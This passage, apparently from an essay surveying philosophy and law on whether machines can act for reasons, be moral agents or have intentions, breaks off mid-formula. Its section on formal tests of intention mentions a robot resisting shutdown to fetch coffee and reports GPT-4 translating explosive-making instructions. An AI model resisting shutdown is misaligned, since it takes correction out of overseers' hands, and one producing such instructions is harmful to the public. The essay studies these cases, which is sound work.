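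In *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, Young (2022) argues that using a weapon that can't act for a wrong reason is morally better than using real soldiers, who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Only soldiers certain to act for the right reason would be preferable on this ground, and even they might not be if using machines saved lives. Young's ranking is plausible if malice makes a killing worse and indifference does not. Someone who found a sociopath's indifference as troubling as a racist's malice would reject it.

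*Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, a later paper by Purves and Jenkins with Skerker, objects that autonomous weapons disrespect the people they kill, an objection that doesn't depend on the killer's virtue. On this view, soldiers give up their right not to be attacked by other people, who can understand the value of the life they are taking, but keep it against machines. This explains why the enemy soldier might have a complaint. But a gunner who shells a map reference several miles away knows nothing about the particular people there. If the gunner's general understanding that shells kill people is enough, it is not obvious why a commander's similar understanding isn't enough when the commander launches an autonomous weapon.

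### Whether a machine can act for a reason

These disputes assume that we know what it would take for a machine to have a reason. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes the reasons why something happens from the reasons for which an agent acts. If Sandis misses a lecture because he overslept, oversleeping explains his absence, but it wasn't his reason for staying away. If he sees a doctor because he keeps oversleeping, oversleeping is his reason for going. There are always reasons why a robot behaves as it does, and we can find them by studying its program and surroundings. The question is whether a robot can also act on considerations that it takes to favour what it does.

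Suppose a weapon holds its fire when an ambulance comes into view. The red cross on the side may simply have triggered a rule. Engineers could find out more by changing the scene. If the weapon also spares a tank with a red cross painted on it, but fires on a farm cart full of wounded people, it is responding to the painted cross. If it spares the cart and any other vehicle in which it detects wounded people, including kinds it has not encountered before, it is responding to something much closer to what makes holding fire right.

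That wouldn't convince everyone that the weapon had a reason, since Purves and colleagues could say that it still lacked the necessary attitudes. But the evidence about belief in language models makes it harder than it was in 2015 to defend the claim that every machine lacks them. If a theory requires only a belief and a desire for acting for a reason, it may not exclude machines in principle. Semler argues that even a machine without consciousness could act for moral reasons.

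Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) take the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. They argue that current systems lack genuine agency because they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives instead of truly pursuing goals in their environment. This describes a landmine well, but it is less convincing for a language model that books a trip or repairs a program, since users give such models goals that no developer listed in advance. Training still shapes how the model pursues those goals, but upbringing does the same for people, and we don't usually say that this leaves people without reasons.

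### Rules for a machine that is not an agent

If a machine isn't an agent, its lack of a motive may matter less, because the moral rules for agents may not apply to it. Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves drew this conclusion in a 2017 chapter, *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing*. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Robot Ethics 2.0*, they argue that robots aren't really moral agents, so the ethics of robots should be consequentialist, meaning that only results count. But the people who build robots are moral agents, so it could still be wrong for them to build robots that behave this way.

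Many people think a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others, even though the result would be better. This constraint applies to what agents do. If the wind blows a runaway trolley off a track with five people on it and onto a track with one, no one has broken a rule, and we can be glad that only one person died. Talbot and colleagues in effect treat a robot's behaviour as more like the wind's than the surgeon's. But an engineer who builds a robot to kill one person whenever this saves five is still in a position more like the surgeon's.

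*Getting machines to do your dirty work* (Francis and Karhu, 2023) describes why Talbot and colleagues think an engineer might sometimes be justified in programming a robot to kill. Even if it would be wrong to kill one person to cure any number of headaches, it might be permissible to impose a 0.01% risk of death on someone for a 0.01% chance of curing a billion headaches, if the moral objection to causing harm shrinks faster than the probability of the harm. An engineer might then be justified in programming a robot to kill one person to cure a billion headaches, provided there was only a 0.01% chance that the situation would ever arise.

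Francis and Karhu doubt that objections to harm work so differently from reasons to help. They also point out that the argument applies to few real products. If each driverless car has a 0.01% chance of facing some terrible choice, and a company sells 100,000 cars, the chance that none of them will face it is 0.9999 to the power of 100,000, or about 0.0045%, so the company can be almost certain that its rule will kill someone.

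Francis and Karhu nevertheless agree that engineers may sometimes program a machine to do what a person may not. They reject the principle that a machine should do whatever an impartial human ought to do in the same situation. They also think it is misleading to talk about what machines "ought" to do. Thomson held that a toaster ought to toast bread, in the sense that one that doesn't is defective. In that sense, a weapon ought to fire whenever it receives an authorised order, even if the target is an innocent civilian, so this "ought" is clearly not a moral one.

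Their main example, like Jackson's, is about what someone can know. Ali, Bianca and Annabelle have a disease that is about to develop into one of three equally likely types. All three patients will get the same type, but each is safe from a different one, so without treatment two will die and one will survive. A drug would cure those two but kill the third.

If a doctor knows that Bianca is the one who would survive without the drug, then giving it means killing Bianca to save the others, and most people think that is wrong. If a doctor can't find out who would survive and has to decide at once, the drug lowers each patient's risk of death from two in three to one in three. Francis and Karhu think this second doctor may give it. Now suppose that engineers must program a medical robot before the disease develops. Who would survive will be known by the time the robot acts, but the engineers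 don't know it when they write the program. They may therefore program the robot to give the drug, even though a human doctor who knew what the robot's instruments showed would have to refuse.

A serious objection is that the engineers know that, whichever type develops, a fully informed doctor would have to refuse the drug, so it seems that they should refuse it now. Francis and Karhu reply by imagining three separate drugs, one each for Ali, Bianca and Annabelle. Ali's drug halves his risk of death and does nothing to anyone else, so it seems right to give it to him. The same is true of the other two. But giving all three is the same as giving the original drug. Anyone who accepts each of these steps would find it hard to reject the conclusion that giving the original drug is right, though a utilitarian could draw a different lesson, that the informed doctor should have given it too.

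Johann Frick's stricter test accepts a procedure only if every step can be justified to each person at the time, including steps that a machine performs in place of a human. The robot would fail because nobody could justify the drug to Bianca once her type was known. Frick describes a doctor who starts an automatic process that picks ten of 100 paralysed children by lottery, kills them in medical experiments and uses the results to cure the other 90. Starting the process seems monstrous, even if every child has better prospects with it than without it.

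Francis and Karhu reply that it is a category mistake to call a machine's behaviour justified or unjustified, and that only the human decisions to program and start it need justifying. To explain why Frick's process still seems monstrous, they change the case so that the doctor presses a button that instantly kills ten children at random, and researchers then study their bodies. The new case seems just as bad, although the machine never kills a child whom the lottery has already picked. So the wrong probably lies in killing children for research, and Frick's test isn't needed to explain it.

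Francis and Karhu face a harder problem in deciding what a nurse should do on learning that the robot is about to kill Bianca. If the nurse should stop it, there was little point in programming it that way. Francis and Karhu suggest limiting their claim to machines that nobody can stop. Alternatively, the nurse might have to respect the program, as people respect the result of a fair lottery. The first suggestion would apply to few real cases, since any sensible hospital would want to be able to switch the robot off. The second would be very demanding for the nurse, who would have to let the robot kill Bianca.

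### What is left if a machine has no motives

Suppose a driverless car with no motives swerves to avoid two pedestrians and breaks a cyclist's leg. We can still ask the questions we asked about the tyrant who spared a prisoner for the publicity, but some of them now concern other people.

The car earns no moral credit for saving the pedestrians, but its engineers may deserve some if they wrote the program out of concern for people on the road and not only to satisfy a regulator. Purves and colleagues mention a possible "merit gap", in which a machine does something admirable and nobody deserves the praise. They think this is much less worrying than having nobody to blame.

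If blame falls on anyone, it has to fall on people. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots should be able to recognise human expressions of blame and respond to them appropriately. Blaming a robot could be a good way to correct its mistakes, but a machine can learn from a reprimand it didn't deserve.

A machine without motives also can't have an excuse. In *Autonomised harming*, Eggert (2023) observes that soldiers who kill innocent people are often partly excused because they were under duress or had poor information, and infers that weapons should follow much stricter rules than soldiers do. This inference seems mistaken, because an excused killing is still wrong, so the soldiers weren't permitted to kill those people either. The same prohibition can apply to what soldiers do and what engineers program weapons to do.

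The question of whether the swerve was permissible changes most. If Francis and Karhu are right, the car did nothing permissible or impermissible. But we can ask whether the engineers were allowed to give it a rule that would sometimes injure a cyclist to protect pedestrians, and whether the company was allowed to sell the car. The answers depend on what the engineers and the company could have known about the risks, just as whether Jill chose the right drug depended on what she could have known. On Thomson and Scanlon's view, the answers don't depend on anyone's motive. For a defender of double effect, they also depend on whether the engineers meant the car to use cyclists as a means of protecting others.

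Eggert raises a remaining difficulty about the cyclist's rights. We usually think that someone violates a right by failing in a duty. If the car has no duties and the engineers did everything they should, it seems that nobody violated the cyclist's rights and the broken leg was bad luck, like an injury from a landslide. Eggert finds that unsatisfying. The cyclist could still have a claim to compensation, since people can owe it for harm they caused or benefited from, even if they are not to blame.

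The question of what the act lets us predict applies to machines unchanged. Other cyclists will meet cars running the same program, so they have good reason to want to know what made this one swerve.

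## Moral agency without human mental states

The usual account ties moral agency to moral reasons and responsibility, but in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders propose that a machine can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. On their view, a driverless car that breaks a cyclist's leg could be the moral agent that did the harm, even if its engineers did everything they should. Critics reply that nothing without feelings can be a moral agent. Semler has more recently argued that a moral agent needs beliefs and desires but needn't feel anything.

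### Good and evil without a mind

Floridi and Sanders start from the fact that we can describe the same thing in different ways. They call the set of observable features used in a description a level of abstraction. At any given level, something is an agent if it has three properties. In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) revises the proposal and illustrates it by supposing that we watch various things through a video camera for 30 seconds.

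- Interactivity: the thing and its surroundings can act on each other. A postbox passes, but a rock doesn't, at least in 30 seconds.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus from outside. A pendulum passes, but a thermostat doesn't.
- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so it can learn. A pendulum fails this test, while a person passes all three.

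Floridi's main example is Menace, a system for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. Anyone can run it as a program, but Michie used matchboxes. Each of the 304 positions that Menace can face has its own box, which contains beads in a different colour for each legal move. To make a move, the operator picks a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads picked during the game. After a draw, the operator replaces each of those beads with two of the same colour, and after a win, with four.

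Suppose a box holds two red beads and two blue ones, and the operator draws red. If Menace wins, the box will hold five red beads and two blue, so the chance of drawing red next time rises from 50% to about 71%. If Menace loses, the chance falls to 33%. After enough games, Menace never loses.

Someone who watches a single game can't tell that Menace learns, so at that level it isn't adaptable and isn't an agent. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees it improve, and at that level it is an agent. But someone who can also see the boxes and the operator's instructions sees that the instructions never change. The apparent change in how Menace plays is only a change in the number of beads, so at this level it is again not an agent.

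The same reasoning applies to a language model. A user who corrects a model and gets better answers for the rest of the conversation sees it adapt, while its developer sees fixed weights processing a longer and longer text.

Strangely, this means a company could stop its program from being an agent, at least for its customers, by publishing the code. Floridi accepts that agency depends on the level, but holds that we choose a level for a purpose and must justify the choice. He also warns against concluding that something isn't a moral agent just because we can trace its behaviour to a designer at some level, since neuroscience might one day lead us to say the same about people. The warning is fair, but it makes the choice of level very important, and we can't use the three properties to make it.

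In Floridi's sense, an agent is a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil. We set a threshold to decide whether the agent is good or evil. Suppose an email filter learns its user's preferences, and people agree that it may misplace at most 2% of messages. A filter that misplaces 7 out of 500 (1.4%) is then good, and one that misplaces 12 (2.4%) is evil.

But one of those 7 messages might have been a hospital's letter about a test result, while all 12 might have been newsletters. Giving lost hospital letters more weight would take a moral judgement that the filter doesn't make. Floridi acknowledges that people use ethical judgement to choose the tolerance. He also doubts that mathematics can capture everything relevant to judging people this way.

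### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi answers the objection that nobody can sensibly blame an email filter by separating accountability from responsibility, which most people treat as the same thing. An agent is accountable for any good or evil it is the source of. It is responsible, and so deserves praise or blame, only if it also had the right intentional states, such as knowing what it was doing and meaning to do it. Motives and beliefs therefore matter only to responsibility, not to whether something is a moral agent or whether it did good or evil.

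Floridi counts a rescue dog that finds a missing person as a moral agent because it did good. The dog isn't morally responsible, because the search is a game to it. Floridi also gives the example of Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were. Floridi calls him accountable for these evils but not responsible for them.

The two examples don't support the same conclusion. Oedipus knew that killing one's father is wrong, and tried to avoid it. His ignorance excuses what he did, but he was still a moral agent. The dog never had the understanding that would make an excuse necessary. So Oedipus's case shows that a moral agent may not be responsible for a particular act, which few people would deny. It doesn't show that something incapable of responsibility can be a moral agent.

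The separation has practical uses. Teams build software partly from components other people wrote, and programs can interact in ways nobody foresaw, so investigators may never find one person who was at fault. Floridi suggests dealing with the harmful program directly. Its owners can monitor and modify it, disconnect it, or delete it without keeping a backup, much as antivirus software repairs, quarantines or deletes an infected file. If one copy causes harm, they should treat the other copies the same way, provided those copies would behave identically, which the owners can't assume if the program learns.

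This is sensible advice, but it would be just as sensible if we called the program faulty instead of evil. Floridi and Sanders remove a human bias from the search for the source of a harm, because we no longer have to assume the source was a person. But as an account of moral agency, their proposal largely addresses a different question. People who ask whether a machine could be a moral agent usually want to know whether it could do the right thing because it is right, and counting misplaced emails doesn't answer that question.

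### The people behind the machine

*Un-making artificial moral agents* (Johnson and Miller, 2008) rejects the proposal because computer systems remain tied to the people who make and use them. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020), a review of the debate, says that Johnson and Miller regard machines as prosthetics. An artificial hand may grip a cup by itself, but it does so for the person wearing it. Johnson had argued in 2006 that computer systems will always be products of human behaviour, however independently they operate.

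The philosopher Thomas Powers replies that the argument would also count against people, because parents supply a child's DNA, a kind of hardware and software, as well as its upbringing. Developers do have more control than parents, who don't choose a child's genes one by one and can't retrain a child the way a developer can retrain a model. But this mainly shows that developers have more responsibility than parents, not that the machine has none. One party can have more responsibility without another having less, as when a woman talks her brother into robbing a shop and both are to blame.

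Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction to argue against them. They distinguish the user's view of a program from the designer's, and imagine that a table controls everything the program does. If the program can't modify the table, the designer's view shows how it differs from a person, and they conclude that it isn't a moral agent and that the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. They also hold designers responsible for programs that can rewrite their own tables, because the original design strongly influences how such a program changes. This is a convincing argument that designers shouldn't escape responsibility by building something unpredictable, but it is less convincing as an argument that no self-modifying program could be a moral agent, for the reason that Powers gives.

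### Why feelings might be necessary

Himma accepts the standard view that moral agency requires free choice and knowledge of right and wrong, and that both presuppose consciousness. Knowing right from wrong includes having moral concepts, understanding basic principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. He argues that moral agents are accountable, and that it is irrational to praise or censure something that can't feel pride or shame.

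Himma allows that a sufficiently sophisticated machine might be conscious, so his view isn't simply a prejudice in favour of humans. But the argument about praise and censure proves too little. Suppose a brain injury has left a man unable to feel shame, and he cheats a pensioner out of her savings, knowing that it is wrong. Telling him off may be pointless, but he is still to blame. Himma could answer that the man is conscious in other ways, but he would then need to explain why those other experiences matter.

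In philosophy, a "zombie" is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way, but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that such a creature couldn't be a moral agent, and that algorithms resemble it because they make decisions about people without feeling anything. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason if it has never felt pain. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping does so only because it is following an instruction, not because the person's arms ache. On this view, a machine that feels nothing can have values only as a list of items with numbers attached, at most.

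Véliz also rejects Floridi and Sanders's two main distinctions. She argues that their notion of autonomy is too weak because a tornado can also move without human help. That is true, but autonomy is only one of their three requirements, and a tornado doesn't meet another, the ability to learn. Her objection to separating accountability from responsibility is stronger. Calling something a moral agent already implies that it can deserve praise or blame, so something that can never deserve either isn't a moral agent.

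Some of Véliz's other evidence is out of date. One example is software that advertised expensive, low-quality colleges to people in poor areas. It couldn't ask whether this was right or refuse to continue, and Véliz wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. A language model asked to write such advertisements can now object that they exploit vulnerable people, and it may change its answer when the user gives it a relevant reason. Véliz could still say that this only imitates responding to reasons, but she can no longer use the machine's behaviour as evidence, so her argument depends on whether responding to a reason requires feeling.

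She also worries that treating algorithms as moral agents will let the people who design and use them escape blame. Companies may well be tempted to use this excuse, which is a good reason for courts to reject it. But that temptation has no bearing on whether a machine could be a moral agent, just as the temptation to blame junior staff doesn't show that they aren't moral agents.

### Semler's demanding criteria

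Semler keeps the usual definition of a moral agent and asks which of its requirements depend on consciousness, meaning subjective experience. Semler does require that information be available for memory and reasoning, which some philosophers call access consciousness, but a philosophical zombie, which has no experiences, would have that too.

Moral agents must be able to act, which on the standard theory means that their beliefs, desires and intentions cause what they do in the right way. Semler argues that such states often involve no feeling. A traveller who packs a passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but probably has no experience of believing it. A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling any longing. But the traveller and the teacher are both conscious, so these examples show only that particular beliefs and desires needn't be felt,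 not that a creature with no feelings could have them. For that, Semler relies on theories that define such states by what they do. Some theories instead define desire by pleasure, and Semler objects that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure can't be the desire itself.

Moral agents also need moral concepts, which is why toddlers don't qualify even though they can act. Someone with the concept of wrongness can apply it in new situations and can tell a moral rule from a convention, such as which side of the plate the fork goes on. An agent could have a concept of pain without having felt any. Besides the concept we get from our own pain, we have one that we apply to other people, and an agent with only this second concept could know that people try to avoid pain, that it changes how they behave, and that causing it is usually wrong.

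The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno compares an agent without moral emotions to a blind woman with a device that identifies the colour of whatever she touches. She can't fully grasp why certain colours make people feel calm or happy, and Rodogno concludes that she lacks the full concept of red. Semler replies that the woman can learn these connections from others and work some out herself, for instance by reasoning that people may associate red with anger because blood and fire are red. It seems too strict to say that she has no concept of red, though she is missing something.

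Suppose Aleks could get home faster by a route on which he would injure a bystander. To be responsive to moral reasons, he has to notice the risk of injury, treat it as a reason against taking that route, and be able to change his plans because of it. Véliz thinks he must also feel the pull of the reason. Semler asks us to imagine learning that someone had made many sensible moral decisions, adjusting each one to the facts, without any feelings influencing her. We wouldn't conclude that she had been ignoring moral reasons. This seems right. Feelings can also get in the way, as when fear or self-interest makes it harder to do what one knows one should.

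### Understanding and motivation

An agent might follow moral rules perfectly without understanding the reasons for them. Semler holds that a moral agent needs this understanding, and uses the philosopher Alison Hills's account of it. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusions about similar cases. For example, a person who understands why it is wrong to read a friend's diary can work out that it is also wrong to read her messages. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling.

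Véliz argues that moral agency requires the capacity to feel. She says people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour only because they have felt some pain themselves. She also cites psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and can report what others consider wrong, but feel no guilt and don't seem to appreciate moral reasons. But Semler suggests that psychopaths may be moral agents who understand morality and behave badly, or that they may fall short because of problems with reasoning and self-control, which many of them also have. The evidence from psychopaths therefore can't settle whether moral agency requires feeling, especially since psychopaths are conscious.

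Semler also doubts that we understand others because we have had a little similar experience ourselves. Having been sad doesn't enable someone to understand severe depression, and we can know that making an octopus suffer is wrong even if we have no idea what its suffering is like. But perhaps we wouldn't know that its suffering matters if we had never suffered ourselves. Semler admits that no known creature has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that such a creature could exist is partly speculative.

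An agent that had never felt pain would have to learn how bad a burn is from other evidence, such as how much people will give up to avoid one. It might learn this quite accurately. A zombie that has injured someone might be able to explain why this was wrong and offer to pay for the treatment. The victim might reasonably wish that it also felt sorry, but it is hard to say what the zombie has failed to understand about its duties.

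Motivation is a harder problem. Véliz follows David Hume, who held that beliefs can't move us to act morally without passions. Semler replies that people don't do everything for the sake of pleasant feelings. Most philosophers accept that we sometimes help others for their own sake, or because it is right. An agent without consciousness could desire that other people do well, and might even be less selfish than we are, since it wouldn't enjoy satisfying its own desires.

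This reply works only if something can want an outcome without feeling anything. If a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, Semler's agent can have desires, and Hume's requirement may be no obstacle. But if wanting something means caring about it in a way that can hurt or please, the agent has no desires and can't act intentionally. Véliz and Semler therefore disagree more about what a desire is than about morality.

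Semler's approach is a better way to look for human bias than Floridi and Sanders's, because Semler keeps the original question and examines whether one requirement, consciousness, is needed. Those who think it is must then explain what a moral agent would be unable to do without it. Some can appeal to theories on which holding someone responsible is mainly a matter of emotions such as resentment and guilt, and Semler concedes that supporters of these theories won't be convinced. The argument also doesn't imply that existing machines are moral agents. Semler excludes cash machines and simple chatbots, and expects that building an artificial moral agent would be very difficult.

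### Choosing between equally able agents

Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agents Unlike Us* that even if someone did build a machine that was a competent moral agent, we could have reason to prefer an equally competent human for some decisions. This preference might seem like mere favouritism toward our own species, since we have no reason to prefer one of two equally competent human doctors. But a machine that isn't conscious would differ from a human because it would not feel emotions and nobody could wrong it. Semler thinks these differences matter in some relationships and for some kinds of responsibility.

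Suppose a woman and her brother must decide whether their dying mother should have another operation. A machine might weigh the medical facts and their mother's wishes as well as her brother would. But she may want to make the decision with someone who will also grieve, and a machine's good judgement can't give her that. When a hospital ranks 40 strangers for a transplant by rules everyone has accepted, it is much less clear what the feelings of whoever applies the rules would add.

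The woman's preference would be a bias in favour of humans only if she would also reject a conscious machine that had loved her mother, just because it was a machine.

### Asking which practices should include machines

Behdadi and Munthe think the debate about moral agency has become unproductive. Its participants often use the term in different senses, and their disagreements give little guidance to anyone deciding what to do with a machine. Behdadi and Munthe propose that we ask how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding one another responsible, instead of asking what makes something a moral agent.

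We can therefore answer differently for different practices. A hospital might require a program to give reasons for its recommendations, as a junior doctor must, but not allow it to accept a patient's consent to surgery. The hospital could consider how useful the program is, what harm it might do, and how working with it affects the way staff treat one another. It could also change the program's role over time, as parents give growing children more responsibility.

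Behdadi and Munthe add that, when we are unsure whether something is a moral agent, it is better to wrongly treat it as one than to wrongly exclude it. This underestimates the danger that Véliz describes. If a hospital wrongly treats its program as responsible for a death, the managers who bought the program may escape blame, and the patient's family may never get a proper answer.

They are more persuasive about a problem that everyone in this debate faces. Any criterion strict enough to exclude machines may also exclude some people, and one loose enough to include all the people we want to include may let in machines. If we required a fluent explanation of one's reasons, for example, a chatbot might pass while a man with a speech disorder failed. A critic who suspects a criterion is biased toward humans should therefore also check which humans it excludes.

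Unlike Floridi and Sanders, Behdadi and Munthe openly replace the original question with a different one, and for many practical purposes theirs is better. But we still face the original question when we ask whether a practice suits the thing we apply it to. Behdadi and Munthe observe that if we hold machines responsible because doing so is socially useful, we may have to ask whether to hold infants responsible for the same reason. Most people would say no, even if it made the infants behave better, because a baby can't yet understand what it did. A hospital that "blames" its program because this improves the program's recommendations may only be doing maintenance. To find out whether it is doing more, the hospital needs to know whether the program can respond to moral reasons.

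## Intention in formal definitions, in law and in public judgement

A hospital that wants to know whether its program responds to reasons could start by finding out what the program is trying to achieve. Most theories of intention assume that the agent is a person, but some computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to apply to anything that makes choices.

### A test for intention

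If someone acts in order to get a result, they lose their reason for acting once the result is guaranteed anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants. If the plants were certain to grow whatever she did, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends to make them grow.

The same test separates an intended result from a side effect. In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose Bob values the insurance money at 100, his garage at 40 and Alice's car, which he would be a little sorry to lose, at 5.

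| Situation | Bob burns the garage | Bob leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 100 − 40 − 5 = 55 | 0 |
| The insurer will pay anyway | 55 | 100 |
| The car will burn anyway | 55 | −5 |

If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so the loss of the car is a side effect. In symbols, an agent that does a intends the outcome o if, for some alternative act a′,

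EU(a) ≤ EU(a′ with o guaranteed)

where EU is expected utility by the agent's own lights. Means count as intended as well as ends. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, because it would skip that step if nobody could switch it off.

This simple test fails when an agent has more than one sufficient reason. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) imagine that Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. He wants both of them dead, and either death would be reason enough. If one death were already guaranteed, he would still plant the bomb to cause the other, so the simple test implies that he intends neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would remove his reason to act.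 That set contains both deaths, so he intends both. If he only wanted Rufus dead, the set would contain only Rufus's death, and Sibella's would be a side effect.

Ward and colleagues build on this definition but find a flaw in it: it treats the best outcome the agent considers possible as the intended one, even if the agent can't influence it. Suppose a video app earns reward when the user keeps watching, and earns the most when the user falls asleep with the app running. The older definition implies that the app intends the user to watch only in the cases where the user has fallen asleep, which the app did nothing to cause. Ward and colleagues' version requires the agent to believe that its act influences the outcome.

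### What the test needs to know

To apply the definition, we need to know how the agent thinks the world works. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man driving to his uncle's house to murder him is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead and killed him, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he believed the pedestrian was someone else.

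What an agent intends also depends on how finely we divide up what happens. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit a man whose body will stop it. If we list the collision and the man's death as separate outcomes, the person who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If we list only the death, they intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this dependence, and suggest the second description for an agent who can't imagine the collision without the death. This is awkward for defenders of the doctrine of double effect, who need to know whether the death is a means, because an agent could escape the charge of intending the death by drawing finer distinctions.

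What an agent intends can also depend on what the agent might have done instead. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He could have taken another job that paid the same and would have pleased his parents. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is the other job.

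These requirements apply to both humans and machines. But when we judge people, we usually fill in the alternatives and outcomes without noticing, because we know what people tend to care about. Someone has to specify them for a program, and may choose them to get the answer they want.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

Researchers often can't tell what a program's model of the world is, so Ward and colleagues also offer a test based only on behaviour. They guarantee an outcome and watch whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that this test agrees with their original definition if the agent would act optimally under any change to its surroundings and changes its behaviour only to do better.

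Researchers applied this test of intention to programs that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One program had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end as usual, so getting the coin was not, on its own, its reason for running there. A program that had trained with coins in many places did change its route, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

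Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, by changing the prompt. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, the model recommended aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical attention.

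In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have alerted the model to what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. It would help to try a third prompt in which the user names the explosive but says that they don't know how to make it. If the model refuses that request too, then it didn't change its behaviour because the outcome was guaranteed. Every such test needs a control of this kind because language models are so sensitive to wording.

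The behavioural test is also easy to pass. A thermostat passes because it stops heating a room that is warm anyway. Ward and colleagues answer that the test is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent, a position close to Dennett's view of belief.

### States of mind in law

Criminal liability generally requires a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, according to a Just Security article on crimes involving generative AI. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, distinguishes purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Bob's purpose was to collect the insurance, and he destroyed Alice's car knowingly. If he had realised that the car might catch fire and gone ahead anyway, he would have been reckless about it. If the risk had never occurred to him, though it should have, he would have been negligent.

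The law often goes further than the formal test and treats a nearly certain side effect as intended. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) calls this oblique intent, a term that goes back to Jeremy Bentham. Suppose someone puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on the aircraft. On Ward and colleagues' definition, the passengers' deaths are a side effect, just like the loss of Alice's car, but a court would still call the bomber a murderer. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they define only direct intent. A law that used their definition alone would let off a program that predicted deaths and proceeded because they made no difference to its profits, so lawmakers would also have to consider what the program predicted.

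Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, point out that a private intention may not matter at all in contract law. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), Zehmer had signed an agreement to sell his farm and later claimed he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Gervais and Nay conclude that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and not a property of minds.

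That describes contracts well but is less convincing for crimes. Juries may have to infer what a defendant had in mind, but good evidence of an accident would still change the verdict. Gervais and Nay themselves say criminal law is the harder case, because intent there is a foundation for moral blame.

### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, assume that current AI programs don't have intentions in the way humans do. If liability depended on intention, a company might escape liability by replacing an employee with a program. They propose that courts presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They would also hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to an objective standard, usually reasonable care, whatever those people were thinking. Where the law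 already requires more than reasonable care, as it does of someone who manages a client's money, the company using the program would have to meet the higher standard.

This seems to treat programs more harshly than people, who can sometimes avoid liability by showing that their state of mind was innocent. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law is lenient with people for a particular reason. A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Without that protection, people who weren't sure of their facts might keep quiet even when they were right. A program has no liberty to protect, and fear of a lawsuit doesn't silence it.

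Ayres and Balkin are right to ask what the criterion is for before extending it to machines, but they overlook the developers, who do fear lawsuits. If a company had to pay whenever its carelessness led its model to produce a false statement about a politician, it might train the model to avoid the subject of politicians, and users would lose true information as well as false. Ayres and Balkin say that listeners' interests wouldn't justify a subjective standard, since the law doesn't excuse a malicious speaker because people wanted to listen. But that standard exists partly to keep public debate lively, and software that avoids politicians could dampen debate just as overly cautious newspapers could.

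Ayres and Balkin apply their proposal to invented facts. Suppose someone asks a language model to list a neighbour's crimes, and it makes some up. They compare the model with a badly designed product, and would ask whether the developer chose the training text carefully, tested the model, filtered its output and warned users. They think it makes no sense to ask whether the model was malicious, and that comparing it with a careless journalist is misleading. A user who published the list would face the ordinary law of defamation, and should have known that models sometimes invent things. They expected the user's duty to check the output to relax as models became more reliable.

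They handle copyright in a similar way. In the United States, wilful infringement can cost up to $150,000 per work, but in their view a model can't infringe wilfully. They would let a company claim fair use only if it had taken reasonable steps to reduce copying, such as filters that block long passages from the training text.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame also works without intention. They compare what the agent did with each alternative, and take the highest result of

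blame = δ × (N − c) / N

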